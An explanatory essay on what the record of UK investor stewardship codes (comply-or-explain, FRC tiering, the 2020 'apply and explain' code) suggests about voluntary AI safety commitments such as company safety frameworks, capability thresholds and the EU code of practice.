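# What Investor Stewardship Codes Teach About Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

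## How stewardship codes and AI safety commitments work

A stewardship code is a set of principles on how institutional investors, which invest other people's money, should act as shareholders. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which also writes the governance code for British company boards, adopted the first one in July 2010. Japan and many other countries followed. Goto's *The Logic and Limits of Stewardship Codes* describes the codes as generally non-mandatory, and as a way of urging investors to use their shareholder rights more actively. An investor that publicly accepts a code becomes a signatory and undertakes to report on what it does.

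Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made somewhat similar voluntary promises since 2023. Many now publish which dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. Much as with stewardship codes, an organisation publicly promises to take care over work that outsiders cannot easily watch, and much of the pressure to keep the promise comes from the people who read it.

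### The chain from saver to company

Suppose a teacher pays into a pension. The pension fund (which the codes call an "asset owner") hires a fund company (an "asset manager"), which buys shares in a supermarket chain and several hundred other companies. If the supermarket does badly, the teacher ends up poorer. But the teacher probably doesn't know about the holding, and the manager decides whether to keep it.

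In *Rebuild system for savers, not market makers*, the economist Kay finds the word "ownership" confusing when applied to shares, because it covers several rights that often belong to different people. One person's name is on the share register, another decides when to buy and sell, someone decides how to vote, and the saver bears the eventual gain or loss. Custodians, trustees, investment consultants, advisers and online platforms may also sit between the saver and the company. Kay accepts that some of this is efficient specialisation, but attributes most of it to people "looking over each other's shoulders", with each firm in the chain pursuing its own business goals.

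The chain used to be shorter. UK insurers and pension funds owned 52% of UK listed companies in 1990 and just over 4% in 2020, according to *From principles to prosperity* by the Institute of Directors (IoD), a British association of company directors. Kay's figures show a smaller fall, from 40% in the early 1990s to under 20% two decades later. Professional asset managers, many of them American, took over many of these holdings. Some of the largest run index funds, which buy shares in every company in a market index instead of picking a few, so they hold thousands of companies and have limited staff to monitor them.

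A shareholder who dislikes how a company is run can sell, vote or talk. Shareholders vote at meetings on matters such as who sits on the board and how much the executives earn, and firms called proxy advisers sell recommendations on how to vote. Talking to a company to try to change how it is run, for instance by pressing the chair to drop a risky takeover, is called engagement. The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Stewardship Code 2026* has one principle for engagement and another for exercising rights such as votes. Voting and engagement matter more to index funds than to other investors, because an index fund has to keep holding a company for as long as the company stays in the index.

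Engagement also has a free-rider problem, which a stewardship code has to work against. The manager who does the work pays for all of it, but any rise in the share price benefits every shareholder, including rival managers. Each manager would therefore prefer that another did the work.

### Comply or explain

Most stewardship codes centre on "comply or explain", an approach that predates them. In 1992 the Cadbury Committee, which the FRC and the London Stock Exchange had set up, wrote a code for the boards of British listed companies. One of its rules was that the same person should not be both chairman and chief executive. The committee knew that no single set of rules would suit every company, so under "comply or explain" it let companies depart from a rule as long as they said so and gave reasons.

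*Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2009) describes how the comply-or-explain system is supposed to work. A body writes the code. Each company compares its own practice with each provision, decides whether the provision fits, and publishes a statement of where it complies, where it does not, and why. The body that wrote the code has no further role. Shareholders read the statement, judge the reasons, and take them into account when they buy, sell or vote. If enough of them find a departure unjustified, the share price should fall, and that prospect should deter boards from departing without good reason. On this view, a company that departs from a provision for a good reason is still in line with the code as a whole.

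There is a case for leaving readers to judge a company's explanations. A bad departure from the code would hurt shareholders, so they have a motive to look. The code can stay short because it need not anticipate every unusual case, and no enforcement agency is needed. When the European Commission suggested that regulators should decide whether a company's explanation was complete enough, the FRC objected. It argued in a 2012 paper that explanations are addressed to shareholders, and that regulators should help shareholders judge them rather than judge in their place.

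Stewardship codes apply this device to asset managers. Under a code for company boards, companies write reports for asset managers to read, whereas under a stewardship code the managers write the reports and their most important readers are their own clients, typically pension funds. According to the Financial Reporting Council's *FRC promotes improved reporting by signatories to the Stewardship Code* (2015), better reports are meant to help asset owners judge whether their manager is delivering and help those who value engagement pick the right manager, which gives managers a commercial reason to engage. Since 2020 the UK has used a stricter form, "apply and explain", in which signatories must apply every relevant principle and show how they did. The FRC now also assesses the quality of reports before it lists an applicant as a signatory, according to the law firm Linklaters' *UK FRC's streamlined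 Stewardship Code 2026 redefines long-term sustainable value*.

Neither Seidl and colleagues nor the FRC set out a list of what has to be true for all this to work, but both accounts take three conditions for granted:

- Someone reads the reports.
- The reader can tell a good report from a bad one.
- The reader can act on the difference, for instance by moving money to another manager.

Each condition is useless without the others. If a pension fund reads every report carefully but cannot tell real engagement from a description of engagement, it will reward whichever manager writes better. If it can tell the difference but chooses managers on fees alone, the manager with the better report gains nothing. If nobody reads the reports, the easiest option for a manager is to copy what a competitor wrote last year.

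### A useful explanation and an empty one

The second condition is easiest to see with an example. Imagine a code with a provision that asset managers should publish how they voted at every company they hold. Two managers do not fully comply, and each has to explain. Both statements here are invented. The first manager writes:

> We publish our votes at 310 of the 350 companies we hold. The other 40 came to us in March, when we bought a smaller fund company whose voting records are on a system we cannot yet read reliably. Until we have moved those records across, we will send any client the record for a given company within a week of their request. We expect to publish all 350 from next January.

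The second manager writes:

> We take our voting responsibilities seriously and disclose our voting activity in a manner that we believe to be appropriate and consistent with the long-term interests of our clients.

A client can check the first statement in January. The second is boilerplate, generic text that any signatory could have written, so readers learn almost nothing about this one. It would be true whether a manager published every vote or none, and no later event could show it to be false.

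The standard for a meaningful explanation comes from two meetings between companies and investors in December 2011, recorded in the Financial Reporting Council's *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'?* (2012). Participants wanted explanations specific to the company. They proposed that a meaningful one should set out the background, give a convincing rationale, describe what the company is doing about any extra risk, and indicate whether the departure from the code is temporary. The FRC also warned that a stated reason can be uninformative. For example, a board could write that it had combined the roles of chairman and chief executive because it considered this the right thing for the company, without telling shareholders why.

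Companies often departed from the code for company boards without giving a real reason. Seidl and colleagues read the 2006 compliance statements of 129 of the largest UK companies and sorted each departure by the kind of explanation given. In about 15% of departures, the company only admitted the departure. In another 17%, it described what it did instead without saying why, and 9% fell into a category that the researchers call "empty justification". Together, these made up around four in ten departures, in a system that depended on companies giving reasons. Some of them will have been harmless, such as a temporary gap on a committee, and many of the remaining companies did explain themselves properly.

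Companies may write boilerplate out of caution rather than bad faith. Some of the company representatives at the 2011 meetings worried that a frank account of something like a review of the board's performance might lead to a lawsuit, and others worried about the press. Vague statements give critics less to use. Boilerplate also appears when there are no departures from a code to explain. A signatory that claims full compliance can write "we monitor our holdings regularly" without telling its clients anything useful.

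### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, covers the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. All twelve frameworks include measures to prevent misuse of a released model. Nine have capability thresholds, and eight include conditions under which the company would halt development.

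The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a predefined level of dangerous capability that triggers stronger protections or restrictions once a model crosses it. A promise based on such a threshold therefore has an if-then form. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example. If a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, then the developer may release it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it.

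It is hard to tell whether the "if" condition has been met. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would ask capable novices to build the weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group that had no model. Developers mostly use much easier tests, such as questions on chemistry and biology. A model that fails these is probably a long way from the dangerous ability, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model has it, since the model may have memorised similar material. A careful developer therefore leaves a buffer and applies the stronger safeguards when the tests suggest that the model is near the threshold, before anyone has shown that it is over it.

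The conditional form also has political appeal. People who expect dangerous models soon can support such a commitment because they think it will soon take effect, while those who think the danger is remote can support it because, if they are right, it will cost little more than the testing. The Carnegie Endowment paper presents this as a compromise between the two camps, and it does seem to be one, at least until a model comes close to a threshold and the required measures start to cost money.

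OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently" minimised the risks, and a model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach Critical is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened security, put monitors on all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal uses of the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI itself had defined the threshold, run the tests, interpreted the results and decided what "sufficiently" meant.

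Stewardship signatories report every year on things they do all the time, whereas much of an AI safety framework concerns what a company will do in a situation that has not yet arisen. A company can easily make such a promise, but keeping it can be very expensive.

### Three kinds of promise

The term "voluntary AI commitments" covers at least three kinds of commitment, which differ in who wrote the text and who can change it.

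In a **joint pledge to a government**, several companies sign one text and a government announces it. The advocacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the first seven companies to make such a pledge, in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sixteen companies made another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes a promise by each company to publish its own safety framework.

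**Each company writes its own safety framework.** It chooses the thresholds and the wording, and it can revise both. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and the middle of 2026. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, which dates mostly from 2023. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it announced the rewrite less than two weeks after the Astra statement, as its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. (A security incident had occurred shortly before at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.) Revision can be reasonable, since a threshold from 2023 may be a poor one by 2026, but outsiders have to work out whether a company has corrected its promise or loosened it.

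**Some codes are open for companies to sign but were written by others.** The main example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and the code is one way for a company to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

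A company can make all three kinds of commitment at once. OpenAI joined both pledges, wrote its own framework and signed the EU code. It has since published a document explaining how its practices fit the EU code and a California law (OpenAI, 2026). A stewardship code is closest in form to the EU code, because in both cases someone other than the signatories wrote the text and a public body lists the signatories. It differs most from a company framework, whose author is its only signatory.

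The UK has had a stewardship code for sixteen years and Japan for twelve, long enough for regulators and researchers to study who signed, what the signatories wrote and how they voted. AI companies have been making safety commitments for a little over three years. No published study seems to have compared the two directly, so any attempt to use the older record to predict what will happen to the newer commitments has to rely on analogy. The analogy might fail because an asset manager's report has an obvious reader in the pension fund that pays the manager and can leave, while it is much less clear who, if anyone, has that role for an AI company.

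## The first UK Stewardship Code, 2010 to 2019

In February 2009, a few months after the British government had rescued several large banks, the prime minister asked the banker Sir David Walker to review how their boards and owners had behaved. In *A review of corporate governance in UK banks and other financial industry entities*, Walker (2009) found that many boards had approved their executives' plans without properly challenging them. He also thought that large investors had neglected their responsibilities as owners. Shareholders could lose no more than they had invested, whereas taxpayers had ended up with "effectively unlimited liability" for the major banks.

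Walker wanted fund managers to talk to boards before a crisis, and he thought selling the shares was a poor substitute. He called a sale a blunt instrument, because boards often ignore it and it is not aimed at any particular decision (Davies, 2020, *The UK Stewardship Code 2010-2020*).

Walker doubted that regulators could order investors to behave like this. He expected more from standards that investors regarded as their own, and the fund managers he consulted pushed him further toward that view. Some of them objected to the suggestion that engaging with companies was better than trading their shares. In his final report, Walker accepted both as legitimate businesses. He said a fund manager should tell clients which one it was in and commit to a stewardship code if its business included active engagement.

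The FRC put the code together quickly, taking most of the text from a statement of principles that the institutional investors' own representative body had first published in 1991. According to Davies, the investors had revised that statement in 2002 to head off an earlier proposal for an official code, and this worked for a few years. The FRC applied the new code to investment in all listed companies, although companies outside finance seem to have governed themselves reasonably well in the crisis. A revision in 2012 added detail but kept the same approach.

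### Seven principles and a disclosure rule

The code had seven principles, each a sentence long. Institutional investors should:

1. publish a policy on how they carry out stewardship;
2. have a policy on conflicts of interest, and publish it;
3. monitor the companies they invest in;
4. set guidelines on when and how they will step up the pressure on a company;
5. be willing to act together with other investors;
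6. have a policy on voting and on disclosing their votes;
7. report periodically on their stewardship and voting.

Five of the Code's seven principles called for a document of some kind. The guidance under these principles was more demanding, especially after 2012. It called on investors to spot problems early, vote all their shares, and not support the board automatically. If a board would not listen, they could make a public statement or propose a resolution at the shareholders' meeting.

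Signing the code was voluntary, but since December 2010 the conduct rules of the UK's financial regulator, now the Financial Conduct Authority, have required every UK-authorised asset manager to publish a statement of commitment to the code or explain why the code does not suit its business. Managers could decide what to write in either case. Pension funds had no such duty during these years. The Financial Reporting Council listed the signatories on its website but warned that a listing did not mean it endorsed their policies or the accuracy of their statements.

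Davies gives as an example the 2018 statement by M&G, a large and well-respected British fund manager. M&G said that it generally supported the management of the companies it invested in, but would "actively promote changes" when they consistently failed to meet its reasonable expectations, which might mean anything from a new strategy to new directors. Davies finds the statement sensible but almost uninformative, since M&G would probably have put much the same on its website without any code.

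He doesn't put this down to laziness. Under the governance code for company boards, anyone can check whether one person is both chairman and chief executive. A stewardship code tries to change behaviour directly, and the right behaviour depends on the case. Whether to press a retailer to close its weakest shops depends on the retailer, the shops and the year. A manager with several hundred holdings cannot say in advance when it will intervene, any more than the FRC could, so a request for "clear guidelines" produced general ones. (The capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks are an attempt to name the occasion in advance, for a much narrower set of decisions.)

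Voting records are more specific, and early on few managers published them. Professional Pensions' *Stewardship Code failing to boost voting disclosure* reports a count by the shareholder consultancy PIRC. Of 175 asset managers that had signed the code, 27 published all their votes and another 23 published some. A survey by the managers' trade association found much higher disclosure. Professional Pensions' *Investors increase shareholder voting due to Stewardship Code* reports that more than 90% of the 50 institutional investors surveyed voted their UK shares, and nearly two-thirds published their records. PIRC's count is the better guide to signatories in general, because the association relied on what 50 investors reported about themselves, and those who answer such surveys are probably keener on stewardship than most.

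Voting had been rising since long before the code, although the second article's headline also credits the code with the rise. Davies gives turnout on company resolutions as about 20% around 1989, about 50% in 1999 and 58% by 2005.

### Who pays for engagement

The best-known objection to the code is that, given how investors hold shares in British companies, mainstream institutions have little financial incentive to get involved. Brian Cheffins, a professor of corporate law at Cambridge, raised it in 2010, the year the code came out. He restated it in a later article with a colleague who had reached the same view independently (Cheffins and Reddy (2026), in *The Stewardship Code and Shareholder Engagement*).

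In an invented example, a fund owns 2% of a company worth £5 billion, so its stake is worth £100 million. The fund's manager spends £100,000 on an engagement, mostly on analysts' time and meetings. The engagement raises the company's value by 1%, or £50 million. The fund's clients gain £1 million. The manager charges them 0.1% of their assets each year, so it earns an extra £1,000 a year. The remaining £49 million, 98% of the benefit, goes to other shareholders, who paid nothing towards the engagement.

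This investment returns 500 times its cost to the shareholders as a group, but at £1,000 a year the manager would need a century to recover that cost. To recover it within a year, the manager would have to double the value of the company. A manager that charged 0.75% would still need more than 13 years. The clients could pay for the work themselves and be £900,000 better off, but the clients of a rival fund with the same stake would get the full £1 million. A manager that raised its fees to cover engagement would therefore risk losing customers to that rival.

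Davies thinks the problem is worst for index funds. If an index fund improves a company, the index rises a little, and so does every fund that tracks it, so the fund gains no advantage over those competitors. Index funds also lack the staff to judge a company's strategy, because they sell cheap, accurate tracking. *Did the Introduction of a Reputation Mechanism for Stewardship Code Voluntary Disclosures* (Bonacchi, Klein and colleagues, 2023) cites figures for BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. At the end of 2019, BlackRock employed 45 people on stewardship and held shares in 11,246 companies. It spent $13.5 million a year on stewardship, which is roughly $1,200 per company and 0.15% of the about $9.1 billion it collected in fees.

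Managers who pick stocks are in a better position because they study the companies they buy, and one with an unusually large holding gains more from a rise in the share price than its competitors do. But they can also sell, which is quicker and more predictable. Davies describes a study of one such manager, Aberdeen, whose governance specialists wrote reports on the companies it held. After a bad report, Aberdeen met the company's management more often, and its investment team sold shares.

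Much the same happened at Carillion, a British construction and outsourcing company that collapsed in 2018. Institutional investors held about a third of it. They met the board in private, some voted against its pay policy, and they steadily sold their shares. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the board for this, since investors can't engage usefully with a company whose accounts or directors they cannot trust. That seems fair, but Walker had hoped that investors would catch this kind of failure.

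### Reasons a manager might engage anyway

Stewardship work can pay for itself when it is cheap or when a manager can use it many times. Reading the arguments on a proposed merger and casting a vote might cost £500, which the extra £1,000 a year covers in six months. A manager might also spend the original £100,000 on a voting policy for 300 companies, with £100 million invested in each. If the policy raises their value by only 0.2%, the clients gain £60 million and the manager gains £60,000 a year, which covers the cost in under two years.

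This probably largely explains why large managers apply general standards on matters such as independent directors and rarely try to redesign one company's strategy. Reddy (2021), in *The Emperor's New Code?*, expects the same pattern for risks that affect a whole portfolio, such as climate change and pandemics. A manager can ask many companies for the same disclosure at little cost. Reddy sees activist hedge funds as the main investors who work on a single company's problems. They buy a large stake because they have already decided what the company should change. They would do this without a stewardship code, as they did in the United States, where activist funds began.

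Managers can also share the cost. The Investor Forum, a membership body for institutional investors, organised 32 joint engagements in its first five years. According to Davies, members proposed another 25 that did not go ahead because too few other members supported them. The Forum works in private and seems never to have fought a board in public. If ten managers share a bill of £100,000, each pays less, but each would still rather benefit without paying.

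Reputation is another reason to engage. By 2018 about 100 investors, mainly pension funds and other asset owners, had signed the code although no rule required them to sign or to explain why they hadn't. Reputation also seems to affect voting. In research that Davies cites, institutions voted against management on executive pay in 8% of cases, compared with just over 2% across all management proposals. Politicians and newspapers watch how investors vote on pay. Davies found no evidence that reputation led investors under the first code to do anything more expensive than vote.

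Clients could change a manager's financial incentives more than anything else, because the manager's fees depend on them. Bonacchi and colleagues report that Scottish Widows, a pension provider with more than £190 billion and six million customers, has a policy of investing only with signatories to the code. A former investment banker told them that winning Scottish Widows as a client helps a manager win other pension funds. A single mandate from such a client is worth far more than £1,000 a year. But the policy is based on whether the manager is a signatory, so the manager's incentive is to get on the list and stay there. Whether that leads to more engagement depends on what a manager must do to be listed, and before 2016 it had to do little more than publish a statement.

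### The FRC grades its signatories

In 2012 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) argued that regulators should not judge companies' explanations in place of shareholders. But in December 2015 it announced that it would judge asset managers' statements itself and sort the Code's signatories into two public tiers in July 2016. It would first give each firm feedback on its statement, so that the firm had time to improve it. It also planned to ask asset managers for evidence that they had put their approach into practice.

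The grades came out in November 2016, with a third tier for the weakest asset managers. As the FRC's *Tiering of signatories to the Stewardship Code* (2016) defines them, the tiers were:

- **Tier 1:** the signatory describes its approach to stewardship well and openly, and explains any alternative approach.
- **Tier 2:** the signatory meets many of the expectations, but is less open or leaves departures from the code unexplained.
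- **Tier 3:** the statement is still generic, with poor explanations or none, and the signatory has not engaged with the process of improving it.

These definitions cover descriptions and explanations, and do not mention evidence of practice.

The number of signatories in Tier 1 rose from about 40 at the start of the exercise to more than 120, out of nearly 300, by November 2016. More than 200 signatories had approached the FRC to discuss how to improve their reporting. In Blue and Green Tomorrow's *FRC action On Stewardship Code Welcomed By ShareAction*, Catherine Howarth, chief executive of the responsible-investment charity ShareAction, called tiering "a critical tool" for holding fund managers to account. She added that the code would work only if someone monitored and enforced its standards.

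The FRC gave the 40 asset managers in Tier 3 six months to reach at least Tier 2 or be removed from the list. About 20 improved their statements enough to move up, and the other half took themselves off the list, as the FRC (2017) reported when it abolished the tier that August. The disclosure rule still required the managers that left to explain why they did not follow the code, which they evidently preferred to improving their statements.

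By the end of 2018, 200 of the 278 remaining signatories (72%) were in Tier 1. The departures raised this share only slightly, since it would still have been about 67% if the 20 or so managers who left had stayed in Tier 3.

### The Kingman review

In April 2018 the business secretary asked Sir John Kingman, a former Treasury official, for a "root and branch" review of the FRC. Two parliamentary committees had accused the regulator of being timid and too close to the firms it regulated. Kingman's report to the business department (BEIS), *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018), recommended replacing the FRC altogether. The FRC had no meaningful basis in statute, and part of its income came from a voluntary levy, which Kingman thought weakened its incentive to "bite the hand that feeds".

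Kingman called the Stewardship Code well-intentioned but "not effective in practice". He attributed the growth of Tier 1 to signatories expanding their policy statements. He found that the grading was based mostly on what the statements contained and did not measure whether the stewardship had worked. In recommendation 42, he called for a "fundamental shift in approach", with a revised code that would focus on outcomes and effectiveness and better distinguish excellent stewardship from the rest. He also said the government should consider whether new powers were needed to assess and promote compliance, and should seriously consider abolishing the code if it remained "simply a driver of boilerplate reporting".

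Davies agrees that engagement had probably not increased much since 2010, but points out that Kingman did no empirical research on this. Kingman established only that the FRC could not show an increase, because it had assessed policies and not results. Davies also thinks that Kingman made outcomes sound easier to assess than they are. Walker had written that investors should not second-guess management in normal times, so a manager that rarely intervened could reasonably believe that it was following best practice. Someone grading outcomes would need to know how much engagement was right, which nobody had settled.

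### What the rising grades show

A manager could move from Tier 2 to Tier 1 by engaging more and describing it, by describing engagement it had been doing all along, or by changing only who drafted the statement. FRC staff reading the new statement would have had trouble telling which had happened.

The speed of the improvement suggests that firms mostly improved their statements rather than their stewardship. Tier 1 roughly tripled in size within a year of the FRC's announcement. A firm can rewrite a statement in a few weeks using the regulator's comments, but a successful engagement campaign on environmental, social or governance matters takes 35 months on average, according to research that Bonacchi and colleagues cite. An outside body that graded AI companies' safety frameworks by reading them could expect the frameworks to improve similarly quickly, but would need other evidence to tell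 whether the companies had become more careful.

There is a little evidence on whether signatories practised better stewardship. *The UK Stewardship Code and investee earnings quality* (Lu, Christensen and colleagues, 2018) examined large listed UK companies in 2013. Reported profits include estimates, such as how much of the money owed by customers will arrive, and executives can use these estimates to make a year look better than it was. If signatories watched their companies closely, we might expect more reliable profit figures where they held shares, but the study found no such relationship. Large or long-held investments did seem to be associated with effective stewardship, whether or not the investor complied with the code.

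An earlier thesis behind this work, *Does Compliance with the UK Stewardship Code by Institutional Investors…* (Lu, 2016), is closer to the question about grades. It used investors' disclosures to score how well they complied, similar to what the FRC was doing at about the same time. Higher scores were not associated with better earnings quality either.

These null results have limits. The data predate the FRC's grades, and earnings quality is only one of the things that a good steward might improve. The companies were also large, with strong boards and plenty of public information, as Routledge (2020) notes in *Stewardship regulation and earnings quality*, so attentive shareholders may have had little left to correct. (Routledge ran a similar test in Japan and got a more favourable result for companies with weak internal governance.)

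The main evidence on the other side comes from Bonacchi and colleagues, who tested whether the grades themselves changed anything. They compared 245 companies from the FTSE 350, the index of the largest listed UK companies, that each had at least one Tier 1 investor with 964 other London-listed companies whose institutional investors had not signed the code. They looked at proposals from 2014 to 2018 that management backed and the proxy adviser ISS recommended voting against. An average of 9.66% of votes went against management at the companies with Tier 1 investors, compared with 3.82% at the others.

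That gap alone is weak evidence, because the companies in the first group are much bigger. Changes over time are more informative. From 2014–15 to 2017–18, after controls for size, profitability and other differences, votes against management rose more at companies where Tier 1 investors held more of the shares. These companies also reduced their carbon emissions relative to the comparison group, and appointed more women and more independent directors to their boards.

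The researchers repeated the test with 338 companies on the Frankfurt stock exchange that also had Tier 1 investors. Germany had no stewardship code, so a Tier 1 investor had less to gain there from looking like a good steward. The British companies improved more than the German ones on all three measures. The researchers found no comparable improvement around 2012, when the FRC revised the code without grading anyone. Bonacchi and colleagues conclude that the public grades gave investors a reputation to protect. A BlackRock managing director told them that the grading had led the company to re-evaluate and focus more on its environmental and social work.

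This is better evidence than Kingman had, and he may have underrated the grades. Even if the FRC checks only the text, a manager who wants to keep a Tier 1 grade has a reason to do more, because they need something to write about. But the study does not show that the grades measured stewardship accurately. It left out Tier 2 and Tier 3 investors because they held so few shares, about 2.4% and 1.4% of the average company. It compared Tier 1 signatories only with investors who had never signed, so it could not show that Tier 1 managers engaged more than Tier 2 managers. Its voting figures are totals for each company and do not show who cast the votes. Anything else that changed for large British companies after 2016, but not for small or German ones, could have contributed to the result.

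The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Votes against management are public and take little effort, and Davies had already accepted that reputation could affect them. Voting can also change who sits on a board, although lower carbon emissions are harder to explain this way. None of these studies measured whether investors noticed that a company's strategy was dangerous and persuaded the board to change it, which is what Walker had asked for in 2009. Such conversations mostly happen in private, and the first code did not require anyone to report their results.

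Cheffins and Reddy describe a general view that neither the 2010 nor the 2012 version of the code delivered the promised engagement. Kingman had suggested abolition, but the FRC rewrote the code instead, and from 2020 signatories had to report what their stewardship had achieved.

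## The UK code of 2020 and its shorter replacement in 2026

The FRC finished rewriting the Stewardship Code in 2019, and the new version applied from 2020. It had twelve principles, up from seven, for asset owners and asset managers, and another six for service providers such as proxy advisers, according to IAS Plus' *FRC publishes updated list of successful signatories to the UK Stewardship Code* (2022). Four of the twelve covered how investors deal with companies: engaging with them, working with other investors, escalating when a company does not respond, and using votes and other rights. Many of the others concerned the investor's own organisation, including its governance, staffing and checks on its own work.

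Under "apply and explain", signatories could no longer opt out of a relevant principle by giving reasons. They also had to report every year on what they had done and what resulted, whereas a policy statement under the first code could stay much the same from year to year.

In a hypothetical example, a manager holds shares in a retailer whose chair has served for fifteen years. Under the first code, the manager could write that it engages with boards on succession where appropriate. Under the 2020 code, it would need to add something like that it raised the matter with the board in March, voted against the chair's re-election in June, and saw the company begin a search for a successor in October. A client can check the vote and the search but can't tell whether the vote caused the search, since other shareholders may have been asking for the same thing.

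The FRC now read each report before it put anyone on the list, and it could say no.

### The first round of applications

In March and April 2021, 189 applicants sent in the first reports. The FRC accepted 125 and refused 64. According to the FRC (2021), the unsuccessful applicants commonly left out some principles or gave too little evidence, and relied too heavily on policy statements. Their reports also tended to be weak on how they monitored their service providers.

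Asset owners succeeded much more often than asset managers. IPE, a pensions-industry magazine, reported that 25 of 28 asset owners succeeded, compared with 88 of 147 managers, so 40% of the managers failed. The asset owners were probably keener, because no rule had ever required them to say anything about the code.

Less than three years earlier, the FRC had placed 72% of signatories in its top tier. The two groups are not identical, but stewardship had presumably not got worse since. A well-written policy, which had been enough for the top tier, no longer qualified an investor for the list.

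The FRC named only the organisations it accepted, so a firm's absence from the first list doesn't show whether it was refused or hadn't yet applied. BlackRock, Vanguard and Legal & General were on that list. Schroders, State Street, T. Rowe Price and Goldman Sachs Asset Management joined in March 2022, when the FRC (2022) accepted 74 of 105 second-round applicants. J.P. Morgan Asset Management, BNP Paribas and Allianz Global Investors followed that September, according to Scottish Financial News' *FRC encouraged by quality of reporting from signatories to UK Stewardship Code*. The FRC said that a good number of the second-round applicants had failed the first time.

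Refused applicants received individual feedback and could try again by the end of October, so the penalty was a few months off the list. Managers still took refusal seriously because their clients cared about signatory status. In *The Influence of the UK Stewardship Code 2020 on practice and reporting*, by Tilba, Wilson and colleagues, one manager said that clients had asked whether the firm was a signatory in every invitation to bid for their business in the previous year. Another said that it would be "absolutely horrified" if the FRC turned it down.

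### A longer list without grades

By February 2023 the list had 254 names, and the FRC (2023) had accepted 88 of the latest 105 applicants. The refusal rate had fallen from 34% in the first round to 30% in the second and 16% in this one. The rounds are not comparable, so this fall does not necessarily show steady improvement. All 74 successful applicants in the second round were new to the list, but the 88 in early 2023 added only 19 names, so most of them must have been signatories renewing their place.

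The list reached 299 signatories in August 2025, according to the FRC's *Latest signatories to UK Stewardship Code announced* (2025). The last list under the 2020 code, published in January 2026, had 291: 197 asset managers, 75 asset owners and 19 service providers. The FRC's *Latest signatories announced ahead of transition to UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2026) puts their combined assets at £57.3 trillion. Because that total includes all the assets of a global manager that signs, it reflects the size of the signatories more than how much stewardship they do.

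In March 2021 the FRC said that it might later introduce ways to differentiate the quality of signatories' reports, as the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2022) points out. It decided against this a year later, after asset owners, investment consultants and managers said that the standard for getting onto the list was already high and that the FRC should concentrate on helping more of the market reach it.

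Managers that had just passed had an obvious reason not to want a grade. The asset owners' view is odder, because they were meant to use the reports to choose between managers, though many were also applicants and would have been graded themselves. As a result, a client comparing two signatories could learn from the list only that both had passed. Kingman had wanted a code that distinguished excellent stewardship from the rest. Bonacchi and colleagues had not yet published their evidence that the earlier tiers had changed investors' behaviour.

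### Whether signatories did more

The most favourable evidence on the 2020 code comes from the study by Tilba and colleagues, which the FRC commissioned. In summer 2021, the researchers surveyed 51 asset managers and interviewed people at 18 managers and nine asset owners. Of the managers surveyed, 96% had increased their stewardship staff in the previous one to two years, and 74% had increased their research budgets. Asked whether the code had improved engagement between investors and companies, 61% said engagement had become moderately better, 16% said very much better, and none said it had become worse.

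Interviewees described some of the changes. One small manager had started to publish its votes. Others had set up databases to record whom staff had met at a company and what the company had agreed to do. Some stewardship teams had gained influence over investment decisions, partly because they could now tell colleagues that a regulator expected it. Asset owners said they used to ask managers for their policies and now also asked what their engagement had achieved. This change in what asset owners asked may be the most important finding, although some interviewees doubted that the intended audience read all the reports.

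These are all investors' accounts of their own work. Every participant had applied to join the list, and nearly all the research took place while they were waiting for the FRC's decision. The survey was anonymous and the FRC did not know the interviewees' identities, which would have reduced any temptation to flatter it. But people who volunteer for a study of stewardship are likely to think well of it, and the researchers had no comparison group of managers that had not applied. If the 51 managers were typical of all manager applicants, the FRC was about to refuse around 20 of them.

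The timing also makes it hard to attribute changes to the code. Investors' interest in climate change and other environmental and social issues was growing quickly in those years, and new rules required some pension schemes to report on stewardship. Some interviewees had trouble separating the code's effect from these influences, and one head of sustainable investment said their firm had not changed because of it. Another investor thought the industry had become a little more sophisticated without really changing anything.

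Several interviewees could not say what their engagement had achieved, even when a company did what they wanted. One said that a 40-minute meeting with a chief executive does not prove that the manager changed the world. One engagement on low pay in the pharmaceutical sector took six years, so most annual reports during that time would have had no outcome to describe. A very large manager avoided claiming credit for changes at companies because it expected regulators to object if it appeared too powerful.

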